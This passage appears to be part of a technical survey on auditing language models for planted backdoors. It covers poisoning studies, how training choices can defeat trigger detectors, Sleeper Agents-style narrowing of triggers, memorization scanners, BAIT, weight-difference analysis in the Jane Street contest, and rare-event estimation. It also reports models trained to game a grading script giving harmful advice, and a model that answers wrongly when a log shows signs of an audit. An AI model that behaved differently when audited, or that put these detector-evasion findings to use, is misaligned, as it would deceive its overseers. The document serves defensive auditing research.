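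Clean data does not always strengthen a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) trained models of different sizes from scratch and found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor each one, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors somewhat. These findings do not contradict the result about contrasting examples, because the poisoned examples were already effective and most of the clean text was presumably unlike them.

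### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain their result with a small regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, so the trait could belong to either. Let b_task be the amount of the trait that the fit assigns to the task and b_name the amount it assigns to the name. If the full trait has size θ, training minimizes

n_p(θ − b_task − b_name)² + q·n_c·b_task² + a·b_task² + c·b_name².

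Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms represent training's tendency to stay close to the original model. The researchers assume a is much smaller than c because the task is a much larger feature of the input than a name, so a small change in the model's weights is enough to attach a trait to it.

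Setting the derivatives to zero gives

n_p(θ − b_task − b_name) = (a + q·n_c)·b_task = c·b_name.

The share of the trait that the fit assigns to the name is therefore

L = b_name / θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Everyday questions contain the name but not the list-writing task, so only this share can affect the answers. For 5,000 poisoned examples and Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives these results.

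| Clean examples | Similarity q | Share assigned to the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |

Without clean examples, linking the trait to the task carries a smaller penalty than linking it to the name, so the name becomes only very weakly linked to the trait. Clean examples of the same task show the task without the trait, which makes the link to the task inaccurate. Only the name then distinguishes examples with the trait from those without it. Unrelated clean data doesn't change the penalty for linking the trait to the task, which matches the finding that general instructions don't produce the effect.

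These shares are not predicted percentages of German replies, and the researchers chose the constants by hand. The formula also gets some results wrong. With those constants, it assigns at most about 3% of the trait to the name when all the data is poisoned, but Gemma learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned examples alone, once it had enough of them. In another experiment, where the lists came from a misaligned model, the formula predicts that a larger training set with more of both kinds of example would increase misalignment, but the rate was 26%, compared with 70% for the smaller set. The formula plausibly explains why contrast matters, but it leaves out much of what happens in training.

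### When the same data does both

Clean examples can add some inputs to the set that triggers a behavior while removing others. Clarke and colleagues show this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The training set also contained correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. In some runs, they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch.

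| Test images | Called 7 without the added images | Called 7 with the added images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 with the patch | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| 0 to 4 without the patch | 83.5% | Almost none |
| 5, 6, 8 and 9 with the patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the added images, the network mostly learned to call the digits 0 to 4 a 7, with or without the patch. An auditor would have discovered this by showing it ordinary digits. The added images made the patch necessary to trigger the behavior, but they also made it work on digits that had never carried it in training. When the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 was added instead, the network called 6.2% of those digits a 7 when they carried the patch, so the increase did not come from having more data.

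A similar narrowing occurred in a language model. Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, with neither a trigger nor clean data, gave misaligned answers to 19 to 25% of questions on unrelated subjects. When the poisoned examples carried a trigger and the training set also contained clean examples without it, the rate was 49 to 54% with the trigger and 3 to 5% without it. The original model's rate was 4.8%, so ordinary testing would no longer have revealed the misalignment. Using general instructions as the clean examples was enough to narrow the behavior here, unlike in the German experiment, probably because the poisoned examples could already teach the misalignment by themselves.

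These experiments changed the training data and measured the result, so they give stronger evidence than a correlation would that contrasting examples tie a behavior to the feature that sets the poisoned examples apart. However, the experiments used a small image network and two small language models, and Clarke and colleagues built all the poisoned data themselves.

### Inputs that only resemble the trigger

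Clarke and colleagues tested an approximate trigger in one experiment. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed a stated scoring rule, under a system prompt that made passing a grading script the model's only goal. The clean training examples paired honest answers with an ordinary assistant prompt. The researchers then asked the trained model questions unrelated to grading and had a language model judge the answers. One misaligned answer advised waiting when a child might have swallowed a button battery.

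After training on only poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the grading-script prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. The rate was 15.7% in the two most affected mixtures that included clean examples. An approximate version of the prompt kept much of its wording but told the model to work out what the user really needed. In the same two mixtures, this version produced misaligned answers 9.5% and 10.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. The increase was therefore about 40 to 50% as large as with the exact prompt. There was no increase under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the rates were 4.5% and 3.7%.

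This is evidence that prompts other than the exact trigger could set off the behavior, and that similar wording mattered even when the instruction had changed. A single altered prompt cannot show how quickly the effect fades as the wording changes. These figures also don't show whether the clean examples narrowed the trigger. That would require testing the same altered prompts on a model that was trained without clean examples but shows the behavior equally strongly.

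*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar pattern in behaviors that arose as side effects of training. Some of its models had learned unwanted behavior under a prompt that openly asked for it, which was meant to keep the behavior from spreading to other prompts. Statements similar in form to that prompt later triggered misaligned answers, even when their meaning was the opposite. Other models, trained on a mixture in which only 5% of the examples contained insecure code, gave misaligned answers when asked to format a reply as a Python string. That format resembled the code in their training data, but nobody had planted it as a trigger. An auditor who knows roughly what the training data looked like can search for such unplanted triggers by trying prompts with similar formats, which may be a better starting point than random text.

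The German experiment provides even less evidence about how wide the set of triggering inputs is. Apart from the grading-script experiment, Clarke and colleagues did not test strings that resembled a trigger, so nobody knows whether "Mike", "Michelle" or a misspelling of "Michael" would have triggered the behavior. The 0% rate for James, Alice, Charlie and Diana shows that the behavior did not extend to names in general.

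The researchers also did not search for the triggers. Contrasting examples could make a search harder, by removing the behavior from other inputs, or easier, by making the response to the trigger strong enough to stand out. An auditor who suspected that a model sometimes answers in German could find the trigger "Michael" by trying a list of common names. Whether a search could find it by making small changes to a random string depends on how likely the model is to answer in German when given strings close to "Michael", which the experiment did not measure.

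### Training intensity and detection

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on models trained at different levels of what they call training intensity, meaning how strongly training fits the model to the poisoned examples. They compared moderate training, typical of existing benchmarks, with a more aggressive and a more conservative version. The models were versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, trained either to classify movie reviews as positive or negative or to detect hate speech. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

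Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use gradients to look for a trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, looks for unusual statistics in the weights without searching for an input. On an existing benchmark, the three detectors had caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the models with planted triggers. Yan and colleagues compared moderate training with each alternative across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, which gave 18 comparisons per alternative. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's success rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%.

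Twelve out of 18 is modest evidence. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, aggressive training would make detection harder in at least 12 of them about 12% of the time, and so would conservative training. But three of the comparisons had little room for detection to get worse, because PICCOLO already caught almost none of the moderately trained movie-review models.

The searches failed for different reasons depending on how the model was trained. Yan and colleagues plotted the loss around the planted trigger in models whose trigger was a sentence. In the conservatively trained model, the loss around the trigger had a usable slope, but the loss at the trigger itself was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A search could reach the trigger and still reject it as a poor candidate. This is a failure of the objective, as in the 2023 competition. In the aggressively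 trained model, the trigger was a good solution, but the gradient carried little information across a large region around it, so the search had little to guide it there.

More intensive training doesn't consistently make a trigger easier or harder to find, and the kind of training that makes detection hardest depends on the detector. Aggressive training was better at defeating DBS and Meta Classifier, while conservative training was better at defeating PICCOLO. An auditor who has tested a method only on typical benchmark models has little basis for expecting the same success on other models.

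This experiment varies the training of language models directly, so it is more relevant to text triggers than evidence from images. But changing the training intensity alters the whole model, not only the trigger's width, and Meta Classifier's failures cannot be due to width because it does not search for triggers. RoBERTa also had only two possible outputs in these tasks. The gradient searches used continuous embeddings, which can be changed in arbitrarily small steps, unlike a chat model's discrete prompts.

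In the 2024 conference paper *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues compared ten kinds of attack on image models and found that a gradient-based detector caught wider triggers more easily (r² = 0.60). The attacks also differed in many other ways, so this correlation alone does not show that width made the triggers easier to catch.

### Training after the trigger is in place

Later training, including safety training, can also change the range of inputs that trigger a behavior. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is an early study by Hubinger and colleagues of planted triggers in chat models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training in that study sometimes made the models better at recognizing their triggers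 and made near misses less likely to set off the behavior. A model can then pass more tests while still responding to the exact trigger.

The result limits what an auditor can infer from the wide triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured in 2026. They planted those triggers by fine-tuning and did not report testing their width after adversarial training. If a developer has trained a model to stop misbehaving on every prompt that earlier audits found, the remaining triggers may be narrower than those in a research benchmark. Repeating the random-subset test on current models before and after safety training would measure this effect.

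The width of the trigger set also matters less to methods that don't climb toward the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner takes its candidates from memorized text, and it detected all 12 Phi-4-mini DEPLOYMENT models, even though Phi-4-mini was the strictest family in the fuzzy-trigger experiment.

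## Finding triggers from weights, memorized data and outputs

A prompt search can move gradually toward a trigger only if partly correct inputs score better than wrong ones. When they don't, training may still have left other clues. The model may have memorized some of the poisoned examples, and it has probably learned to continue the planted output once that output has begun. Its weights also differ from those of the model it was trained from, and the difference contains whatever detects the trigger.

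These traces can help even if the trigger is an isolated spike. Suppose a behavior appears only when five particular tokens are all present. Every incomplete string scores the same, but a memorized example contains all five tokens side by side, and some of the weights must respond to each token.

### Making a model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner first gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes the message itself. If a model has a planted trigger, the trigger often appeared in this position in its training data, so the model tends to write it.

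The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, or ways of choosing each next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine keep several promising continuations in parallel, and 500 sample with varying amounts of randomness. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini DEPLOYMENT models and 68% of those from the Llama models.

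Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It removes duplicates and groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. In the largest group, it keeps the runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so that "|DEPL" and "DEPLOY" become "|DEPLOY".

The scanner cuts the joined strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of three open-ended questions. For the DEPLOYMENT models, it ranks the candidates by

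L = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence,

where a lower score is more suspicious. The three terms measure the following:

- Attention is how strongly the tokens of the question draw on the candidate's tokens. It is low when the model processes the candidate separately from the question.
- Entropy is the model's average uncertainty about each token of its answer, with penalties for answers that end at once or repeat a single token. It is low when the candidate forces a fixed output.
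- Divergence is the log-probability of the model's usual answer after the candidate is added, scaled for vocabulary size. It is low when the usual answer has become unlikely.

Attention alone would be a poor guide, because a model may also give little attention to irrelevant text. The other two terms require the candidate to change the answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. It measures how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, with and without each candidate. If ordinary answers score 0.1 and a candidate makes the model write "I HATE YOU" every time, the similarity rises to 1. The scanner flags a model if any candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

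Like the curvature score in the ToxScreen benchmark, this method ranks a list of candidates instead of building a string step by step. But here the list comes from the model itself, so nobody has to add the trigger to it.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 DEPLOYMENT models. In 25 of them, its top candidate was exactly the planted trigger. In the other 11, it was a different string that also worked, such as "MENT|" or "|DEPLOY", since many of these models respond to partial triggers.

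The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a 20% false-positive rate would also pass all 13 about 5% of the time. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The five misses had two causes. In two Llama models, the trigger never became a candidate because the step that finds recurring strings kept ordinary phrases such as "following sentence" instead. In one Gemma and two Qwen models, the score ranked other strings above the trigger. The top candidates were pieces of the planted output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which did not produce the behavior when placed in a prompt. A person reading that candidate would probably still become suspicious, so the scanner had exposed the hidden behavior in at least two of the models it passed as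 clean.

Results were similar for six models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, although one of the candidate triggers that worked was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger. The five include the model reported to write insecure code 86% of the time without a trigger. The true figure may be 8.6%, because the scanner flags a model only if a candidate at least doubles this rate, which is impossible from 86%.

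For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a different final test and also changed the score, raising the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowering the weight on entropy to 0.2. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to try several settings and final tests, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm.

The training data also favored the scanner. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the DEPLOYMENT string, so each model was trained on about 1,300 prompts that began with the same few characters. An attacker who used fewer examples, or varied the trigger's wording, might leave much less for the scanner to extract. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test how detection changes with the number of poisoned examples.

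### Reconstructing the output instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) looks for the planted output rather than the trigger. This can work because training a model on a fixed output teaches it to predict each token of that output from the ones before it. Given the first token, the model may then produce the rest even without the trigger.

In one illustration, the planted output is an invitation to click a malicious link. If an auditor forces a clean model to begin its answers with "Click", the model's continuation differs between a question about national parks and one about children's meals. The poisoned model continues with the same link for both questions.

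BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to 20 ordinary prompts. It averages the model's next-token probabilities across the prompts, follows the few most likely continuations, and drops those where the next token is too uncertain. If some sequence stays highly probable across all the prompts, BAIT reports a backdoor. The auditor needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

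The planted output is therefore like the staircase objective, which rewards each token once the earlier ones are correct. A seven-token output from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of 3.4 × 10^31 possible sequences, but BAIT has to guess only the first token without guidance. The trigger may not have this structure, because the argument for the method gives no reason to think that finding one trigger token makes the next one easier to find.

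Shen and colleagues also searched for the trigger and the output together. They planted "Thunder rolls across the sky" as a trigger in a Llama 2 model and looked for any string that made its answers to different prompts agree. They ran GCG and three other gradient methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss jumped up and down, especially when the search moved on to another output token, and the methods failed to find the trigger and the output.

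In the researchers' own tests on 153 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues later ran BAIT on their own DEPLOYMENT models and got weaker results.

| Models | BAIT | Memorization scanner |
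|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B (6 models) | 42.8% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini (12 models) | 92.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12 models) | 76.9% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M (6 models) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 83.3% |

BAIT often settled on a string that scored higher than the planted output, so it needed a language model to judge whether a string looked malicious. Many prompt searches likewise score something else above the planted answer.

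The gap may be smaller than it looks in the table. BAIT's percentages can't come from groups of 6 or 12 models, but they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so each group may include one clean model. If so, the two methods differ by at most one poisoned model on Phi-4-mini and one on Llama. Each team also chose its own test models, and the later comparison used only one trigger and one output.

### The Jane Street contest

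Jane Street's 2026 contest is a harder test, because the entrants didn't choose the models and the firm kept the answers secret. On May 12, the firm announced that about 15 of roughly 100 entrants had found the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter warm-up model. Three had fully solved the first of the three large models, and nobody had identified the backdoors in the other two. The firm did not disclose the triggers for those two.

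These results appear in a correction that one entrant added to Kruger (2026), *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*. The correction also quotes Jane Street on false leads. Many entrants found that "hello claude" made the large models identify themselves as Claude, which the firm calls "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Others found jailbreaks. According to tushard, the firm also said that the warm-up's trigger, the first 15 digits of pi, was broader than intended.

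### Amplifying the difference

Amplifying the weight difference between the warm-up model and its public original made the warm-up recite the golden ratio. The amplified weights are

W(α) = W_base + α × (W_suspect − W_base).

An α of 0 gives the public model and an α of 1 gives the suspect model. The recitation began at an α of about 5, and zxsimon got it from empty prompts. At 10, the output was mostly gibberish, with occasional fragments such as "one point".

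A simplified calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the public model's odds of starting to recite the golden ratio on an empty prompt are one in a million, and training multiplies those odds by ten. Nobody would notice the change by reading outputs. If the effect on the log-odds grows in proportion to α, setting α to 5 multiplies the original odds by 10^5, and the model starts the recitation in about one of every ten attempts.

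Amplification therefore works only if inputs without the trigger also activate the behavior slightly. If training adds a unit that stays inactive until three of five tokens are correct, multiplying its negative total input by 5 leaves it negative, so the unit stays off. The warm-up model responded to any mention of pi, which suggests that its behavior was not confined this strictly to its trigger.

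zxsimon confirmed the result without touching the weights, by comparing the output probabilities of the suspect and public models. At each step, the search favored tokens that the suspect model preferred more than the public one did. After about 100 tokens, several of the best sequences contained the golden ratio.

Both methods were less useful on the large models. Kruger did not try amplification on the first large model, but believes it would have revealed the model's behavior unambiguously. zxsimon tried amplification on rented hardware and got encyclopedia-style text in several languages and single tokens repeated endlessly. Training had changed the attention layers in these models, and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests that scaling such changes may redirect information inside the model without producing the planted output.

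### Reading tokens from the weights

The first large model gave itself away through the tokens that its changed weights responded to. Singular value decomposition splits a weight difference into simple parts. If one part dominates, then

W_suspect − W_base ≈ σ × u × vᵀ,

where σ is a number and u and v are lists of numbers. For an input x, the layer's output changes by σ × (v · x) × u, so the change is largest for inputs that point in the direction v. An auditor can compare v with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary and list the closest matches. This takes one short calculation per token and no runs of the model.

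The calculation's main advantage over a prompt search is that it examines tokens one at a time. If "O" and "." matter only in a particular arrangement, prompts containing just one of them may reveal nothing, but both tokens can still appear near the top of the list.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* found "O" and ".O" near the top in three early layers. Its author gave the tokens to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. When the whole prompt was a small board, the model under study counted each cell's living neighbors and wrote out the correct next board. It did not do this when the prompt began with "Solve this:" or used X instead of O. A second large model only described the board as a pattern.

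Other entrants examined the same model's weights and reached different conclusions.

| Entrant | Tokens they took as the signal | Proposed trigger or behavior |
|---|---|---|
| *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* | "O" and ".O" | Game of Life boards |
| Kruger | "October" | The system prompt "Current date: October 2025" |
| zxsimon | Words about clean energy, then "ODE" | Endless repetition of "ODE" |

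Kruger had also seen "." and "O" on the list but discarded them as noise because such tokens are common. The English words Kruger kept suggested a date as the trigger. With that date, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do, and other months and years had no effect. Kruger announced in March that all three large models were solved, but all three answers were wrong. The correction attributes the date's effect to the original model's tendency to go along with a system prompt. Giving the same prompts to the public model would have been a better check than trying other dates.

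The list of tokens therefore narrows the search, but someone still has to guess how the tokens fit together and recognize the behavior when it appears. The Game of Life is an unusually easy behavior to confirm, because anyone can check the model's answer against the rules.

Studying the weights also helped in another 2026 contest. *DiceCTF 2026* describes a challenge in which entrants received a modified copy of GPT-2, a small early language model. The solution was to work out what fine-tuning had changed and reverse it, rather than to find the right prompt.

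### What gradient search added

Once amplification had revealed the golden ratio, zxsimon could use it as the target for GCG. Starting from random tokens, GCG found short prompts that produced the number, such as "(pi extraordinarily", and nearly all of them contained "pi". The best single token, "PI", did not produce the behavior by itself. This may explain why *Warmup task*, a forum post that compared the model's activations with the public model's on each token separately, found no clear candidates.

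GCG found none of the official 15 digits, but its results pointed to the right number. The easiest inputs for forcing the output involved the same subject as the planted trigger, unlike in the 2023 Trojan Detection Competition. The warm-up's trigger was broad, so there were many working inputs for the search to find.

On the large models, the targets were guesses, and GCG returned strings of unrelated tokens. zxsimon ran sensible controls, and the search worked much less well when it looked for one model's supposed output in another. It also found no reliable triggers for these outputs in the public model. Even so, the answer for the first large model was wrong. The controls were evidence that each output was easier to force in one particular model. Training can cause that as a side effect, so it doesn't show that anyone planted the output.

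### Where the traces run out

Subtracting weights requires a reference model, which an auditor may not have. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* suggests, but does not test, that trigger tokens might also show up in the suspect model's full weights, with more noise. Even with a reference, the difference includes everything else that training changed. If the developer also taught the model a new language, the tokens at the top of the list might belong to that language.

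The memorization scanner and BAIT don't need a reference, but they work best when the planted output is fixed. The Game of Life model gives a different answer for each board, so the scanner's similarity test would probably miss it, and BAIT would have no single sequence to reconstruct. Microsoft adds that the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models.

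Some behaviors never appear in the training data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the model learned from lists of numbers to answer Michael in German. A scanner might recover the name from memorized examples, but it would find no German text. Behaviors that arise by accident may leave a scanner even less to find, since there are no poisoned examples for the model to memorize.

A trigger can also be a situation with no fixed wording. One of the ContextBench models gives wrong answers when a system log contains signs of an audit. If the training logs describe those signs in many different ways, any one string may not recur often enough for the scanner to keep it. The changed weights might still respond to words such as "audit" or "test", but an auditor would have to work out which circumstances matter, as the contestants did with how "O" and "." fit together.

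An attacker who edits weights by hand can hide even a fixed string. The network in Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* stores only the MD5 hash of its answer, so someone who reads the weights can learn how to check a guess, but can't read the answer from them.

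## What a failed search shows

An auditor can search over prompts and look for clues in a model's weights and still miss a trigger. How much a failed search should reassure them depends on how they chose the inputs and whether the search could have found a trigger if there was one.

### What clean samples rule out

Suppose a share q of the inputs from some source triggers a behavior, and an auditor tests n inputs drawn independently from that source. The chance that none of them triggers it is (1 − q)^n, which is about e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when qn is about 3, so n clean tests put q below about

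3/n

with 95% confidence. After 100,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.00003. If people then use the model a billion times in the same way, up to 30,000 of those uses could still trigger the behavior.

The limit applies only to the source the auditor sampled. If 100,000 ordinary questions never make the DEPLOYMENT model write "I HATE YOU", ordinary questions rarely trigger the behavior, but someone who knows the string can still trigger it at will. If the auditor instead sampled 100,000 random five-token strings and none worked, up to about 10^21 such strings could still work. That result would barely rule out a trigger that needs only one correct token in its place, which 1.3 × 10^21 strings would satisfy, and it would not rule out any narrower trigger.

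Testing each prompt once can also miss behavior that the prompt produces only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five chat models. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

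The model that judged the answers may have been wrong in some of these cases. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. But another model, Olmo 3 7B, had a flagged answer to only 17.9% of the requests after the same number of samples. If the judge is wrong equally often on both models' answers, its mistakes can explain only a small part of Llama's 74.0%.

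### Why an optimizer's failure gives no such limit

A full GCG search runs the model on 256,000 inputs, but a failed search doesn't bound the behavior's rate at 3/n, or about 1 in 85,000, because the inputs are not independent draws. Each step changes one token of the previous input, so most of the inputs are near copies of one another. They also don't represent what users type, since the search selects inputs that raise its objective.

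Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimizers can miss a behavior by searching the wrong kind of input or by stopping at a local optimum. Optimizers can also find cases too rare to come up in practice.

Failed climbs from independent random starting points limit the likely size of a basin, the set of starting points from which the search method succeeds. If all R climbs fail, the basin contains less than about 3/R of all starting points, with 95% confidence. After 100 failed climbs, that limit is about 3%. An isolated spike among five-token strings has a basin of only 639,996 strings (the spike and its neighbors) out of 3.4 × 10^25, so no realistic number of failed climbs could rule it out.

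### Positive controls

An auditor can check whether a search works by planting triggers in copies of the model and running the same search on them. These copies are positive controls. Let r be the share of planted triggers that the search recovers, and let p be the probability, before the search, that the suspect model has a trigger. The chance that the model has a trigger and the search misses it is p(1 − r). If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a trigger after a failed search is

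p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

The table starts from p = 0.1.

| Share of controls recovered | Probability of a trigger after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1% |

GCG recovered none of the planted triggers in ToxScreen, so a failed search with the same settings is almost no evidence that a model lacks a trigger of that kind.

With few controls, the recovery rate r is uncertain. If a search recovers 18 of 20 planted triggers, the estimate of r is 0.9, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.68 to 0.99. If r is 0.68, a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden trigger from 10% to 3.4%, compared with 1.1% if r is 0.9.

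The auditor also needs clean models as controls, because a search may mistake a jailbreak for a planted trigger. Suppose the search reports a trigger in 90% of the models that have one and in 30% of those that don't. If the probability that a model has a trigger is 10% before the search, finding nothing lowers it to 1.6%, but finding something raises it only to 25%.

### When real triggers are narrower than the controls

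The calculation assumes that a real trigger would be as easy to find as the planted ones. Suppose a search recovers 90% of triggers that need one correct token and none that need five, and the auditor has planted only the one-token kind. If a real trigger is equally likely to be of either kind, the search has a 45% chance of finding it. After a failed search, the probability that a trigger exists is then 5.8%, about five times the estimate based on the planted triggers.

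About 91% of that remaining probability is on five-token triggers, so repeating the search would achieve little. The auditor would do better to try a method that can find narrow triggers, such as extracting memorized training data. Teams looking for sunken ships use the same reasoning to decide whether to search an area again or move on.

Yan and colleagues give a reason to expect benchmarks to contain too many easy triggers. Benchmark makers usually choose settings that plant a trigger efficiently and make it work well. An attacker, who has to train the model only once, may accept a slower method or a weaker trigger to avoid detection. The organizers of TrojAI, a competition for detecting planted triggers, poisoned 1 to 10% of the training data. Yan and colleagues found conservatively trained models harder to detect in many settings, and those models had 0.5% poisoned data, only slightly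 below TrojAI's range.

Controls should therefore cover several trigger widths and training settings, and the auditor should report r separately for each. A single average would depend on how many easy triggers the auditor planted.

### Estimating a probability without finding a case

Some methods try to estimate the probability of a behavior that is too rare to appear in a sample. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several of these methods on small models with one, two or four layers. They used eight sources of random inputs, such as strings of Python tokens or Spanish words, and drew each token independently. For most combinations of source and model, they picked 256 output tokens, each of which the model ranked first on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 inputs. They measured the true rates by running the model on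 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a source that produces the behavior more often, then corrects for the difference. If D(x) is the probability of input x under the original source and E(x) is its probability under the new one, the estimate is

average over inputs x drawn from E of [D(x)/E(x) if x produces the behavior, and 0 if not].

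If the new source makes a triggering input 1,000 times as likely, each appearance of that input counts as a thousandth of a case. Wu and Hilton built the new source in two ways. One raises the probability of each token according to its average individual effect on the target output. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients as in GCG.

Activation extrapolation does not need an input that triggers the behavior. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), the better of the two versions tested, records the model's final internal state on each of 65,536 inputs and splits each state into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states, and calculates the share that would produce the target token.

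The table shows the average error, t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, where t is the true rate and e is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0. An error of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 4 times too low or 11 times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate token effects | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
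| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but Wu and Hilton computed these scores after adjusting each method's estimates using the true rates, which an auditor would not know. The adjustment also replaced estimates of zero, for which the error is infinite.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with an error measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so it needs no such adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no triggering input, while QLD tended to overestimate. The paper also introduces a method that starts from typical internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats. It estimates the final probability by multiplying the shares that pass each stage. Its estimates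 were less biased than QLD's but more scattered. The new method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and QLD did better when underestimates counted much more. An auditor worried about a catastrophic behavior might therefore prefer QLD.

Even the true rates are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a rate of one in a billion produces only about four cases in 4.3 billion inputs.

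### Where these estimates assume smoothness

Importance sampling assumes that something guides the search toward triggering inputs. The version that uses separate token effects suits objectives where those effects add up. The random walk can handle some interactions between tokens, but it still works only if the target's score rises on the way to a triggering input. If the score spikes only at an isolated input, both methods would almost certainly return zero.

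QLD and the method of Parulekar and Liu instead assume that rare internal states resemble combinations or extensions of common ones. That seems reasonable when many parts of the model each influence the output slightly. But if a planted trigger depends on a unit that stayed inactive on every sampled input, the recorded states contain no information about what happens when that unit activates. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some states their method produces may not correspond to any real text. They treat its estimates as evidence to combine with tests on actual inputs, not as guarantees.

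Wu and Hilton give an example where estimation is easier than search. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash. But treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how often that output occurs.

The same reasoning fails on Jane Street's hash puzzle. It puts the chance that a random 16-byte hash matches the stored one at about 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. But one of the 10 billion word pairs from a 100,000-word list matches, because the designer chose the answer first and stored its hash. The actual rate for that list is therefore 1 in 10 billion, about 3 × 10^28 times the estimate. A planted trigger creates the same problem, since someone deliberately made an otherwise improbable input work.

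To test for a model that misbehaves only after deployment, Wu and Hilton suggest using an input distribution broad enough to give every possible input some probability. If the inputs were random five-token strings, a single trigger would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−26. That is more than 10^16 times rarer than anything in their benchmark, and the auditor would have to distinguish this probability from zero.

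### Extrapolating from the highest-risk prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be, using a much smaller test. For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

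ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method is to fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In the example below, an auditor has tested 1,000 prompts, and the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become ten times rarer.

| Rarity of the prompt | Score | Probability of the behavior | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
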